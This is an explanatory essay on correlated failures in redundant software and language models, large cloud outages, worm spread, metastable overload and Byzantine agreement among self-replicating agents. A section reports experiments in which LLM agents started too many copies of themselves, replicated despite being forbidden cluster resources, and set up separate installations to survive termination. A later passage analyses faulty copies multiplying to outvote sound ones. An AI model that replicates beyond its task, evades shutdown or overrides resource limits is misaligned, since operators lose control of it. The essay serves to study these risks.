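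Their reply is partisan, but they could also point to a NASA experiment with 20 versions, run by a group that included one of the critics. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* tests whether design faults cause independent failures, as wear does in hardware parts. The NASA group also rejected independence. Its average version failed on 6,000 inputs in a million and its average three-version system on 200, a 30-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the three-version system would have failed on about 108, so the shortfall was much smaller than in the earlier experiment. The penalty for shared errors evidently varies a good deal between tasks.

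### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Programmers who have never met can still find the same things difficult. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this into a model. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version fails on input x, if a team picked at random writes it. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that one version fails is E[θ], and the chance that two versions both fail is

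E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If versions failed independently, there would be only the first term. The second term is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. So when some inputs are harder than others, even versions written in complete isolation will fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version of a program fails on a random half of those and never on an easy one. Each version then fails on 0.5 per cent of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 0.0025 per cent. They actually fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25 per cent of all inputs and 100 times as many. Two identical copies would fail together on 0.5 per cent, so writing the program twice halves the number of joint failures, whereas independence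 would cut it by a factor of 200.

The correlation between two versions in this example is almost exactly 0.5, so the output of any number of versions is no steadier than that of about two independent ones. A majority of three versions is wrong on half the hard inputs, the same as a single version. If each version failed on 60 per cent of the hard inputs, the majority would do worse than one alone. Using several versions therefore does not always help, and the journal version of Eckhardt and Lee's model (1985) includes a condition for when it does.

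Much depends on whether the versions find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller took this up in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by letting teams use deliberately different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of an input under methods A and B, the chance that one version of each kind fails is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

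The covariance can be negative. If method A always fails on one half of the hard inputs and method B always fails on the other half, each version still fails on 0.5 per cent of all inputs, but the two never fail together, which would be better than independence. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a negative covariance unlikely in practice, but it treats the Eckhardt-Lee result as the worst case, so deliberate variety should at least do no harm.

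Experiments can't establish that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. US aviation rules allow a critical system on an airliner about one failure in a billion hours, or 114,000 years, of operation. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible test could justify assuming independence at that level, and that the arguments for assuming it without a test are too weak. A civilisation that staked its survival on its agents failing independently couldn't justify that assumption by testing either.

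### Language models that err alike

Language models have made N-version programming cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that N versions used to cost about N times as much as one, which kept the method largely within safety-critical work. People are now experimenting with many machine-written versions of a program from one specification. How much this improves reliability depends on whether the same things are hard for different models.

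Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers that models gave on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though no public source linked the two.

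More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than having the same developer, which added only about 2 percentage points of agreement. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a developer or an architecture added about 7 points each, and accuracy mattered less. The models date from 2024 and earlier. If the pattern has held since, the much stronger models of 2026 could make more similar errors than those did.

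These percentages probably overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would choose the same one more often than chance predicts. The answer key may also be wrong for some questions, in which case two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake. Finally, the percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they don't show how often that happens, which is what matters if a system fails whenever its agents do.

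In the same study, 20 models rated how well 60 applicants suited 30 jobs. Models from different companies differed from a human's ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65 between their errors. By the formula for the effective number, averaging all 20 models' ratings would reduce error only as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones. Part of this correlation arises because any mistake in the human's ratings counts as an error by every model.

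Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring. If 20 firms independently judged the same applicants and each interviewed its top quarter, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, roughly the share expected with only five or six independent firms. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too.

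Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one model. Some theorists argue that it can leave job applicants better off on average, because those who receive offers have more firms to choose from. But a population can do better on average and still be more likely to lose everything at once. If farmers all plant the highest-yielding variety of wheat, for example, one fungus can destroy the whole harvest.

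Shared errors also make models worse at supervising each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it gave less accurate models higher marks than they deserved, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. The effect was often larger for models from the same developer. An agent inspecting closely related agents could therefore miss their worst defects every time.

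### Chance errors and shared errors

Two runs of one language model often give different answers because the program chooses its words partly at random, which can make copies look more independent than they are. Models with the same average error rate can differ greatly in how often their copies fail together. If each run has an independent 10 per cent chance of error on every question, two runs are both wrong on 1 per cent of questions, and five runs are all wrong on one in 100,000. If the model is instead always wrong about the same tenth of the questions, any number of runs will all be wrong on that 10 per cent.

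Running the model many times on each question tells the two cases apart. Let θ(x) now be the fraction of runs that get question x wrong, and p the overall error rate. The correlation between the errors of two runs is

ρ = Var(θ)/(p(1 − p))

ρ is 0 if every question carries the same risk and 1 if the model always fails on the same ones. A model that always fails on 5 per cent of questions, and has about a 5 per cent chance of error on the rest, also gets roughly 10 per cent wrong. Its ρ is about 0.47. Asking it repeatedly and taking the most common answer removes most of the chance errors, but the 5 per cent it always gets wrong remain however many times it runs. All the runs also agree on those questions, and a user might easily mistake that agreement for confidence.

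Making a model's output more random may not help much. Wu and colleagues (2024), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that the code a language model wrote varied less than the code it was trained on, and that changing the prompt or the randomness setting did not fix this.

A shared defect also needs something to trigger it. A million copies may all mishandle the same rare kind of invoice and still fail one at a time over several years, because they do different work and encounter such invoices at different times. They fail together when the trigger reaches them all at once, as a date does. Many older programs store the time as a 32-bit count of seconds that runs out on 19 January 2038, wherever the machine is. An attacker who has found a defect can also send the trigger to every copy at once. Giving copies different work in different places therefore protects them better against accidents than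 against attacks.

### What a second design is worth

Diversity costs money and may mean using inferior designs. Six of the 27 missile programs never failed in a million trials, while the average three-version system failed 40 times. Running one of those six alone would have been more reliable, but the acceptance test could not have identified them, since an average version would usually pass its 200 inputs too. Knight and Leveson suspect that it might be more effective to spend the money on better testing or mathematical proof, but they knew of only one experiment that had made the comparison.

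Testers can miss faults that appear only on inputs they didn't think of. A second design can protect against these faults, and it protects better the fewer fatal flaws it shares with the first. Suppose that in the 1,000-year example the whole shared risk, one in 10,000 a year, comes from flaws in the one design that every copy uses. The civilisation then has a 90.5 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and a million more copies of that design would not change this. Now suppose it adds a second design that is just as flawed. If half the events that would destroy all copies of one design would also destroy all copies of the other, the yearly risk of losing everything falls to one in 20,000, and the chance of lasting 1,000 years rises to 95.1 per cent. If the overlap is only a tenth, the chance rises to 99.0 per cent.

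Buying from a different company may not achieve a low overlap, because the models on the two leaderboards were so similar. The Littlewood-Miller model implies that it is better to combine agents that work by different methods, such as a language model and a conventional control program or a trained human crew. People may be especially useful because they differ more from each other than language models do. Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's answers did. Using different methods doesn't protect against losing something they all need, such as electricity.

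Exponential replication tends to reduce a population's initial diversity. If one design doubles every day and another every 1.1 days, and each begins with a single agent, the faster design makes up 87 per cent of the population after thirty days, even though it need not be the safer of the two. To remain useful as a backup, the slower design would need enough reserved machines to run the farms and the power grid alone until somebody repairs the faster one.

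## How faults spread and overload persists

In a large computer network, the operator can send new data and code to all the machines within seconds, so the trigger for a shared defect can easily reach every copy at once. Overload also spreads failure, because when some machines stop, their work falls on the others. The extra load may keep the whole system down for hours after engineers fix the original fault. Companies that run such networks have published detailed accounts of both processes.

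### Blank fields in a policy

Google Cloud rents out computers, storage and AI models. When a customer's program sends a request to one of these services, a program called Service Control checks it against the customer's permissions and usage quotas. Each region has its own Service Control and policy database, so a failure in one region should leave the others working.

On 12 June 2025, Google's Service Control failed in every region at once. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the status page of a customer whose online checkouts were failing that day, reproduces Google's full report. Two weeks before the failure, Google had added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. The code could not handle a missing value, but engineers saw no problem as they introduced it one region at a time, because it would run only after a certain kind of policy change and nobody made one during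 the rollout.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the policy to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields and crashed, then restarted and crashed again. Google (2025) listed errors in more than 70 cloud products, as well as in Gmail and Google Meet. Customers' virtual machines kept running if they had already started.

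Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built a switch for turning off the new check, and within 40 minutes they had used it everywhere. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, such as Iowa, so many Service Control tasks restarted at once that they overloaded the policy database they all needed. Engineers had to limit restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and Iowa took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. Google's status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for the first explanation.

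Google released the code region by region, but this did not help because the data that triggered the defect went everywhere at once.

### Other updates that reached everyone

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a feature introduced in February 2024 was designed to use 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. Tests missed the error because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st value, so the program never tried to read it. The first few released updates also used a wildcard there. On 19 July an update required the program to check for a specific 21st value. The program read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

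The Hacker News (2024) put the number of crippled devices in the millions. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that machines running Linux or macOS kept working because they do not use the faulty file. About 99 per cent of the Windows machines were back online ten days later. Recovery was slow because CrowdStrike's program loads early when Windows starts. Many machines crashed again before they could fetch a corrected file, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

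Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and tries to distinguish human visitors from bots. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled one of its bot-detection files with duplicate entries. The file normally has about 60 entries, and the software that reads it had a limit of 200. The oversized file went to every machine in the network, and much of the web traffic passing through them failed (Cloudflare, 2025).

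Cloudflare generates this file every five minutes. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so some files were good and others bad, and the whole network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack. Three hours after the first errors, they stopped the automatic updates and sent out an older file, and most traffic soon flowed normally.

The company was moving customers from one version of its traffic software to another, so it had a small amount of design diversity. The newer version crashed and returned errors. The older one kept running but still acted on the bad data. It scored every visitor as certain to be a bot, so websites that blocked bots also turned away people.

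AI services have shared components of this kind too. Google Cloud (2026) reports that in February 2026 a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that serves all its Gemini models. Every Gemini model available to customers through the service, from version 2.0 to previews of 3.0, had errors for nearly two hours. A company that kept an older Gemini model as a fallback for a newer one could have lost both.

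Google's defect in Service Control lay dormant for two weeks, and CrowdStrike's for about five months. If a defect lay dormant for two weeks in a population of agents that doubles daily, one defective agent would become 16,384 defective agents before any of them failed.

### How an infection spreads

Google, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent out their faulty files from a central source. A worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, needs no central source. A simple model of its growth is Levins's equation for butterflies, with infected machines in place of occupied meadows. If i is the share of machines infected, then

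di/dt = ci(1 − h − i) − ei

Here c is the rate at which one infected machine would infect others if all were vulnerable, e is the rate at which defenders clean infected machines, and h is the share of machines that are immune because they run different software or already have a repair. A cleaned machine can be reinfected.

At the start i is close to zero, so the outbreak grows if c(1 − h) is larger than e. It dies out if

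h > 1 − e/c

Suppose an infected machine could infect two others an hour and defenders clean it after an hour on average. The outbreak then dies out if more than half of all machines are immune. At ten an hour, more than 90 per cent must be immune. When nobody cleans machines, e is zero and growth is logistic, so the infected share rises exponentially at first and then levels off as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines.

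The best-known measurements come from Slammer, a worm that attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total. Logistic growth at the initial rate would have reached 90 per cent in under three minutes, but the worm's own traffic clogged the networks and slowed its spread.

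Design diversity can stop an infection, but a fast worm may spread even when only a tiny share of machines are vulnerable. The Slammer worm tried random internet addresses, and only about one in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. But each infected machine tried some 4,000 addresses a second, so it found a new victim roughly every 14 seconds. With half as many vulnerable machines, infections would still have doubled every 17 seconds. If defenders had needed an hour to clean each machine, the outbreak would have died out only if fewer than about 300 machines on the entire internet had been vulnerable.

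In the example with two infections an hour, raising the immune share from 45 to 55 per cent crosses the threshold and ends the outbreak. A faulty update that a central source sends to everyone has no such threshold, so the same change would spare only ten more machines in every hundred.

### Repairs travel the same way

The channels that spread faults also deliver repairs. Google switched off its faulty check worldwide in 40 minutes, and Cloudflare sent the good file through the same queue that had carried the bad ones. Cloudflare updates its bot-detection file so often because attackers keep changing their methods. If a worm has infected one machine in a thousand and the number at first doubles every hour, about 6 per cent of machines will be infected when a repair arrives after six hours, and about half if it arrives after ten.

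But a repair can also be faulty. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, which lasted about 25 minutes and resulted from configuration changes meant to protect customers against a newly discovered flaw in widely used web software.

The usual precaution is staged release, in which the operator sends an update to a few machines, watches them for a while, and then extends it to larger groups. If the first group has 1 per cent of the machines and the operator watches it for an hour, a defect that appears within the hour affects only that 1 per cent. After the crash, CrowdStrike began releasing new detection rules this way and gave customers some control over when they receive them. A defect that takes longer to appear can still get through, as Google's did. Google therefore plans to stage its releases of data as well as code.

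Staged release delays urgent repairs. Operators can reduce this delay by reserving the fast channel for changes that only turn something off, since these are less likely to introduce new defects. The switch Google used made this kind of change, and Cloudflare plans to build more such switches.

Self-replicating agents could easily bypass staged release, which works only if somebody controls which design new copies use. If each agent copies its own design, a new design that starts on 1 per cent of the machines and doubles its share daily can reach all of them within a week, even if nobody has finished monitoring the first group.

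Another precaution is to divide a system into isolated cells. Each cell has its own machines, data and controls, serves its own share of the users, and cannot change anything in the other cells. If a fault stays inside one of ten equal cells, it does not affect the other nine tenths of the users. A worm that cannot cross between cells stops spreading once it has infected every machine in its own cell.

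When a cell fails, though, its work has to move elsewhere. On 20 October 2026, a damaged underground cable cut mains power to one of the three zones in Google's London region. A second supply was disconnected for repairs. A main controller and a standby should have started the generators, but they ran identical logic that treated voltage on the disconnected line as a sign of a working supply. The batteries ran out after a few minutes.

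Only one zone lost power, but databases and other programs moved automatically to the two remaining zones and filled them, which caused delays and errors across the region. Google also found that some control programs in the healthy zones depended on the one that had lost power. The main disruption lasted a little over six hours.

If three zones share the work equally, losing one raises the load on each of the other two by half. To avoid overload when that happens, each zone must normally run at no more than two thirds of its capacity. With K equal cells the limit is (K − 1)/K, so ten cells could each run at 90 per cent. Dividing a system into more cells reduces the spare capacity it needs, but it also adds control systems to maintain.

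### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some systems stay overloaded even when they have enough capacity for their normal work. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and receives 80. Users who get no answer within one second give up on the request and send it once more. The service processes requests in order of arrival, including the abandoned ones, because it has no way to identify them.

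If the service stops for half a second, 40 requests pile up. It can answer 20 more requests a second than it receives, so it clears the pile in two seconds and nobody waits long enough to give up. If it stops for five seconds, 400 new requests and 320 repeated ones pile up, and a new request would then have to wait more than seven seconds. Users give up and send their requests again, so 160 now arrive every second and the pile grows by 60 a second. A minute later the service is still answering 100 requests a second, but each answer arrives after the user has given up on that request.

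Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this kind of failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. A metastable failure is an overload that continues after the event that set it off has ended. The five-second stop is the trigger, and the repeated requests sustain the overload. If users repeat each failed request r times and the service has capacity C, overload can sustain itself when demand is above

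C/(1 + r)

In the example, this level is 50 requests a second. Below it, the service recovers by itself from a stop of any length. Between 50 and 100, it runs normally until a large enough trigger occurs. Operators have good reason to run systems in this range because spare machines cost money.

Such a failure continues after its trigger is removed. To end it, the operator has to discard the waiting requests, turn users away until fewer than 50 new requests arrive each second, or add enough machines to answer more than 160 a second. Preventing the failure is easier. If users' programs could repeat only a tenth of their requests, the load would never exceed 88 a second, and the service would recover from the five-second stop on its own.

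Randomised exponential backoff also helps. After each failed attempt, a program waits for a random time before trying again, and it doubles the range of possible waits with each failure. If 10,000 tasks try to reach a database within one second and the database can serve 1,000 a second, most fail. If they spread their attempts over 16 seconds, about 625 arrive each second, which the database can handle. Google said that Service Control lacked this method when the tasks in Iowa restarted together.

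Metastable failures are fairly common among large outages. Huang and colleagues identified 22 of them at 11 organisations from public incident reports (*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, 2022). These failures included at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, over about ten years.

### Fourteen hours in Virginia

AWS had another major outage on 19 and 20 October 2025, in its largest region, northern Virginia. It disrupted thousands of websites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*.

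AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to three copies of one program, which AWS ran in separate locations for safety. The program updates the list of network addresses that other programs use to reach DynamoDB, a database service. Before it starts an update, each copy checks that its list is newer than the one in use. That night, one copy ran so slowly that another installed a newer list between the slow copy's check and its update. The slow copy then replaced the newer list with its own older one. The other copy deleted this older list as outdated, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. None of the three copies had broken down, and a single copy could not have caused this failure.

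Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the outage began, but by then AWS's other systems had fallen behind. A management program must regularly renew its lease on each physical server, and customers can start new virtual machines only on servers with a valid lease. Renewals depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since the start of the outage.

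When the database came back, the management program tried to renew leases on a very large number of servers. The renewals took so long that they timed out, and the program put them back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Machines that customers had already started kept running, but new ones failed to start. The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the management machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease.

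A backlog of network settings then built up, so new machines started without working connections. An automatic system repeatedly took them out of service when they failed health checks and put them back when they passed. The extra checks overloaded that system as well, and it began taking whole locations out of service, including healthy machines. Engineers turned off this automatic response at 9:36 a.m. According to AWS, the outage ended at 2:20 p.m., nearly twelve hours after the original repair.

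Most of the damage stayed in the Virginia region. Customers who kept copies of their databases elsewhere could still use those copies. But Redshift, a service for analysing data, relied on Virginia to check some users' permissions, so those users could not run queries anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half. AWS publishes reports on its most serious outages, and by July 2026 it had listed none for that year.

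### Agents that answer a shortage with copies

An agent that finds its service overloaded may start more copies of itself, which is often the right response. Cloudflare ended an overload of its customer dashboard in November 2025 by running more of its control software in parallel. But every new copy adds work, because it needs a machine, a network connection and usually access to a shared database. A new copy helps only if it adds more capacity than load at the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is a database that all copies use, each new copy makes the overload worse.

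Suppose 80 agents each send one query a second to a database that can answer 100. A brief fault slows the database, and each agent responds to the delay by starting one copy of itself. The 160 agents now send more queries than the database can answer, even after the fault has passed. If they all respond to the continuing delays by copying themselves again, there will be 320 agents and then 640. Users who each repeated their requests once could at most double the load, but self-replicating agents can keep doubling it until they run out of machines.

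Even when new copies relieve the shortage, agents may start too many because the effect takes time to appear. Suppose a new copy needs three minutes to begin work, and an agent running alone doubles the planned number of copies every minute while it is still overloaded. It will have ordered a total of eight by the time the second one starts work, even if two would have been enough. The excess can be even greater when many agents respond to the same shortage. If a service needs ten more copies and each of its hundred agents starts one, it gets a hundred.

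*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models start too many copies. Each of 18 models, three of them in two modes, managed a service on a cluster of computers, and each version ran ten times in each of two tests. In the load test, the agent had to bring an overloaded service back to a healthy level. Three copies in total were enough, and the instructions did not mention copying. In the termination test, the agent had to keep its service available while an automatic process removed its copies. It could succeed only by setting up a separate installation that the process did not touch.

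| Model | Load test: trials with too many copies | Termination test: trials with too many copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both restored the service in every load trial, but Claude started two new copies each time, while Qwen started 66 over the ten trials. In the termination test Qwen showed more restraint than Claude, so a model's restraint in one situation was a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

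Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents show a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication, which somewhat overstates their results. In the load test, 14 of the 21 versions started too many copies at least once, but only seven did so in half or more of their trials.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the load test with four of the models and forbade them to use any of the cluster's resources, which conflicted with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and o4-mini made them in two trials instead of nine. Qwen3-32B still made them in nine. They write that the Claude models stopped all replication, but their table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every trial, though never too many. When they added a threat to shut down and replace an agent that failed, o4-mini made copies in three trials instead of two, a difference that could easily be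 due to chance.

Reasoning before acting seemed to help. Qwen3-32B started too many copies in eight load trials when it reasoned first and in all ten when it did not. A smaller model's written reasoning suggests why. When adding one copy did not lower the load, the model considered that the copy might not be ready yet or the measurements might be out of date, and checked before adding another.

Ten trials are too few to establish that a model is safe. An agent that started too many copies a quarter of the time would have about a 6 per cent chance of never doing so in ten trials. The agents had permission to control the cluster and could add copies with a single command, so the load test provides little evidence about whether they would break rules or defences to replicate. In the termination test, the instructions made uninterrupted service the agent's main task. An agent that set up a second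 installation may have been following those instructions, and the test cannot distinguish this from a drive to survive.

Zhang and colleagues counted the copies that one agent ordered but did not test whether those copies made more. Their results show that agents sometimes order too many copies, but they are not evidence of exponential growth. The tests also cannot show how often agents order too many copies in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues compare the tests to car crash tests, where simple conditions make causes easier to identify. They add that individual developers often run agents without the access controls that large companies use, and they mention one agent that kept adding copies indefinitely because its user had misconfigured it.

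The models in these tests date from mid-2025 or earlier, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the same laboratory, covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It adds a scenario in which agents face persistent threats of termination. In a separate test of agents that build up their own memory and tools, safety reminders and restrictions in the instructions gave only superficial protection.

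A limit on copying that the cluster enforces is probably more reliable than an instruction to the agent, because the agent can't exceed it by misjudging the load or ignoring the instruction. A strict limit would slow rebuilding after a disaster, so somebody must be able to raise it. But faster copying would not have shortened the outages in Iowa, London or Virginia, where engineers had to let work return gradually to keep the recovering systems from failing again.

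## When one faulty copy is enough

When an agent crashes, another copy can usually take over its work. But an agent that malfunctions while still running may do harm that no other copy can undo, for example by opening a dam or releasing a dangerous virus. Extra copies protect against crashes, but each is also another agent that could do such harm.

Adding independent copies lowers the risk of a catastrophe that requires every copy to fail. If any one of N copies can cause a catastrophe, and each goes wrong independently with probability p in a year, the yearly risk is

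1 − (1 − p)^N

which rises towards certainty. While this risk is small it is roughly Np, so it doubles whenever the population does.

If p is one in a million, 1,000 copies carry a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent. After ten doublings there are 1,024,000 copies and the risk is about 64 per cent. To keep it at 0.1 per cent, the developers would have to make each agent about a thousand times safer, within ten days if the population doubled daily.

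A civilisation may face both kinds of risk at once. If each copy has a 1 per cent yearly chance of being lost, as in the earlier examples, and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk with two copies is about 102 in a million, nearly all of it from losing both. With three copies it falls to four in a million, the minimum. A fourth copy makes almost no difference, and each one after that adds about one in a million.

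These figures apply only if every agent can cause a catastrophe alone. An agent that checks invoices presumably cannot, so an operator can let the population grow while giving dangerous powers to only a few agents. The operator can also require two agents to approve any dangerous action. If 1,024,000 agents work in fixed pairs, the chance that both members of some pair go wrong in the same year is about one in two million. But if faulty agents can choose their partners, any two that go wrong in the same year are enough, and the risk is 27 per cent.

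### What identical copies change

Identical copies are more likely to fail together, so having many of them protects less against losing them all. But when one faulty copy is enough to cause a catastrophe, the same correlation lowers the risk, because there are fewer separate chances for something to go wrong. The table shows the beta-factor model's results for 1,024,000 copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in a year.

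| Share of each copy's failures that strike all copies at once | Yearly chance that every copy goes wrong | Yearly chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Practically zero | 64% |
| Half | 1 in 2 million | 40% |
| Nine tenths | 1 in 1.1 million | 10% |
| All | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

In every row, about one copy a year goes wrong on average. Correlation only concentrates the failures in fewer years. In the last row, a failure occurs once in a million years on average, but it affects every agent at once, leaving no sound copy to stop the faulty ones.

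A single design also gives testers only one thing to examine. With a thousand designs, the catastrophe may come from one they checked in a hurry. But if testers overestimate the safety of a single design, they overestimate it for every copy.

Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they share defects but do different work. They can therefore have both weaknesses. Their different work creates many separate chances for one copy to go wrong, and their shared defects may cause the others to miss the fault, as happened when language models marked each other's answers.

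### Well-meaning agents

An agent can do this kind of harm without being defective or hostile. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes agents who want only the common good and can each undertake an initiative that would greatly affect the others. If each acts on its own judgement, somebody will undertake the initiative more often than is best, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

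*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts with a similar effect at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the agent that goes ahead with a harmful plan tends to be the one that most overestimates the plan's benefits.

Suppose an initiative would do one unit of harm. Each agent estimates the initiative's value with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of one unit, and acts if the estimate is above zero. A single agent acts 16 per cent of the time. With five independent agents, the chance that at least one acts is 58 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. For twenty agents to be as safe as one, each would have to raise its threshold for acting from zero to about 1.4 units.

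The curse arises only if one agent can act alone in a way that the others cannot easily reverse, and if each additional agent has some chance of misjudging the situation. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* states the second assumption explicitly. Its examples include the introduction of rabbits to Australia and one nation deciding to use geoengineering against climate change.

The curse also requires the agents' errors to be at least partly independent. If a million copies have the same evidence and make the same error, they all act or all hold back, and the chance of a wrong decision stays at 16 per cent. Copies that have read different reports or talked to different people can make different errors, so the curse applies to them.

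Finally, the agents must fail to take each other into account. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that the curse does not apply to agents as such. If an agent knows that nineteen others had the same opportunity and did not take it, it can treat their restraint as evidence that its own estimate is too high. Agents can also discuss the decision or vote on it. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage acting alone.

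Conformity can also block beneficial initiatives. If the initiative in the example instead brought one unit of benefit, five agents acting independently would almost certainly carry it out, but five who needed unanimous consent would do so only 42 per cent of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. This objection is fair for ordinary initiatives but weaker for the largest risks, because only a civilisation that has survived all its past initiatives can look back on them.

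### Loyal generals and traitors

Optimists can reply that sound copies will outnumber the faulty ones and restrain them. To restrain them, the sound copies need to agree on what to do, even if faulty ones lie to them. Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine when the faulty component behaves arbitrarily, including by sending conflicting messages to others. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger.

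A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. Some of these generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

If one of three generals is a traitor, the loyal ones cannot be sure of acting together. Suppose the first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. The first cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent them different orders. He must attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must retreat whenever he is ordered to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

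The problem has a solution if there is a fourth general. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, the two loyal ones each still have two correct orders out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three orders, so they make the same decision.

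In general, coping with f faulty participants requires at least 3f + 1 participants. If a method let 3f participants cope with f faulty ones, three generals could use it by each acting as f participants. A single traitor would then control only f participants, so the three generals could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, does not lower the requirement.

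Lamport and colleagues' method also takes a lot of messages. Four generals need nine messages to cope with one traitor, seven need 156 to cope with two, and ten need 3,609 to cope with three. Computer scientists have since found methods that need far fewer.

Signatures remove the limit of one third, which exists because traitors can misreport what others told them. If the generals use unforgeable signatures and pass on the signed originals, the loyal generals can detect a commander who sends two different orders. They can then agree on an order however many traitors there are.

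Digital agents can sign messages with a secret key, but copying an agent may also copy its key. A faulty copy could then sign messages as if it were a sound one. Each copy therefore needs its own key, preferably stored in hardware that the copying process cannot duplicate.

Agents can agree on a wrong decision. As Lamport and colleagues point out, a faulty sensor may supply meaningless values, and their methods ensure only that every processor uses the same values. If the generals vote on a plan, signatures prove who cast each vote, but a majority of traitors still wins. A vote also cannot stop a traitor who can act alone. Sound agents can restrain a faulty one only if the equipment requires a joint decision, as with a floodgate that opens only when most of its controllers order it to.

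Defects that all copies share are a more serious problem. When Google's Service Control crashed in every region, all its copies failed within seconds. Byzantine agreement can protect copies of one design against faults that arise in a few of them at a time, but not against a fault in the design itself.

### A faulty minority that copies itself

Engineers who use these methods normally set the number of participants in advance, but self-replicating agents can change it. Suppose there are 10,000 agents with one vote each, and one is faulty. The faulty agent and its copies double daily, while the other 9,999 do not copy themselves.

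| Doublings | Faulty agents | All agents | Agents needed (3f + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11,023 | 3,073 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 14,095 | 12,289 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 18,191 | 24,577 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 26,383 | 49,153 |

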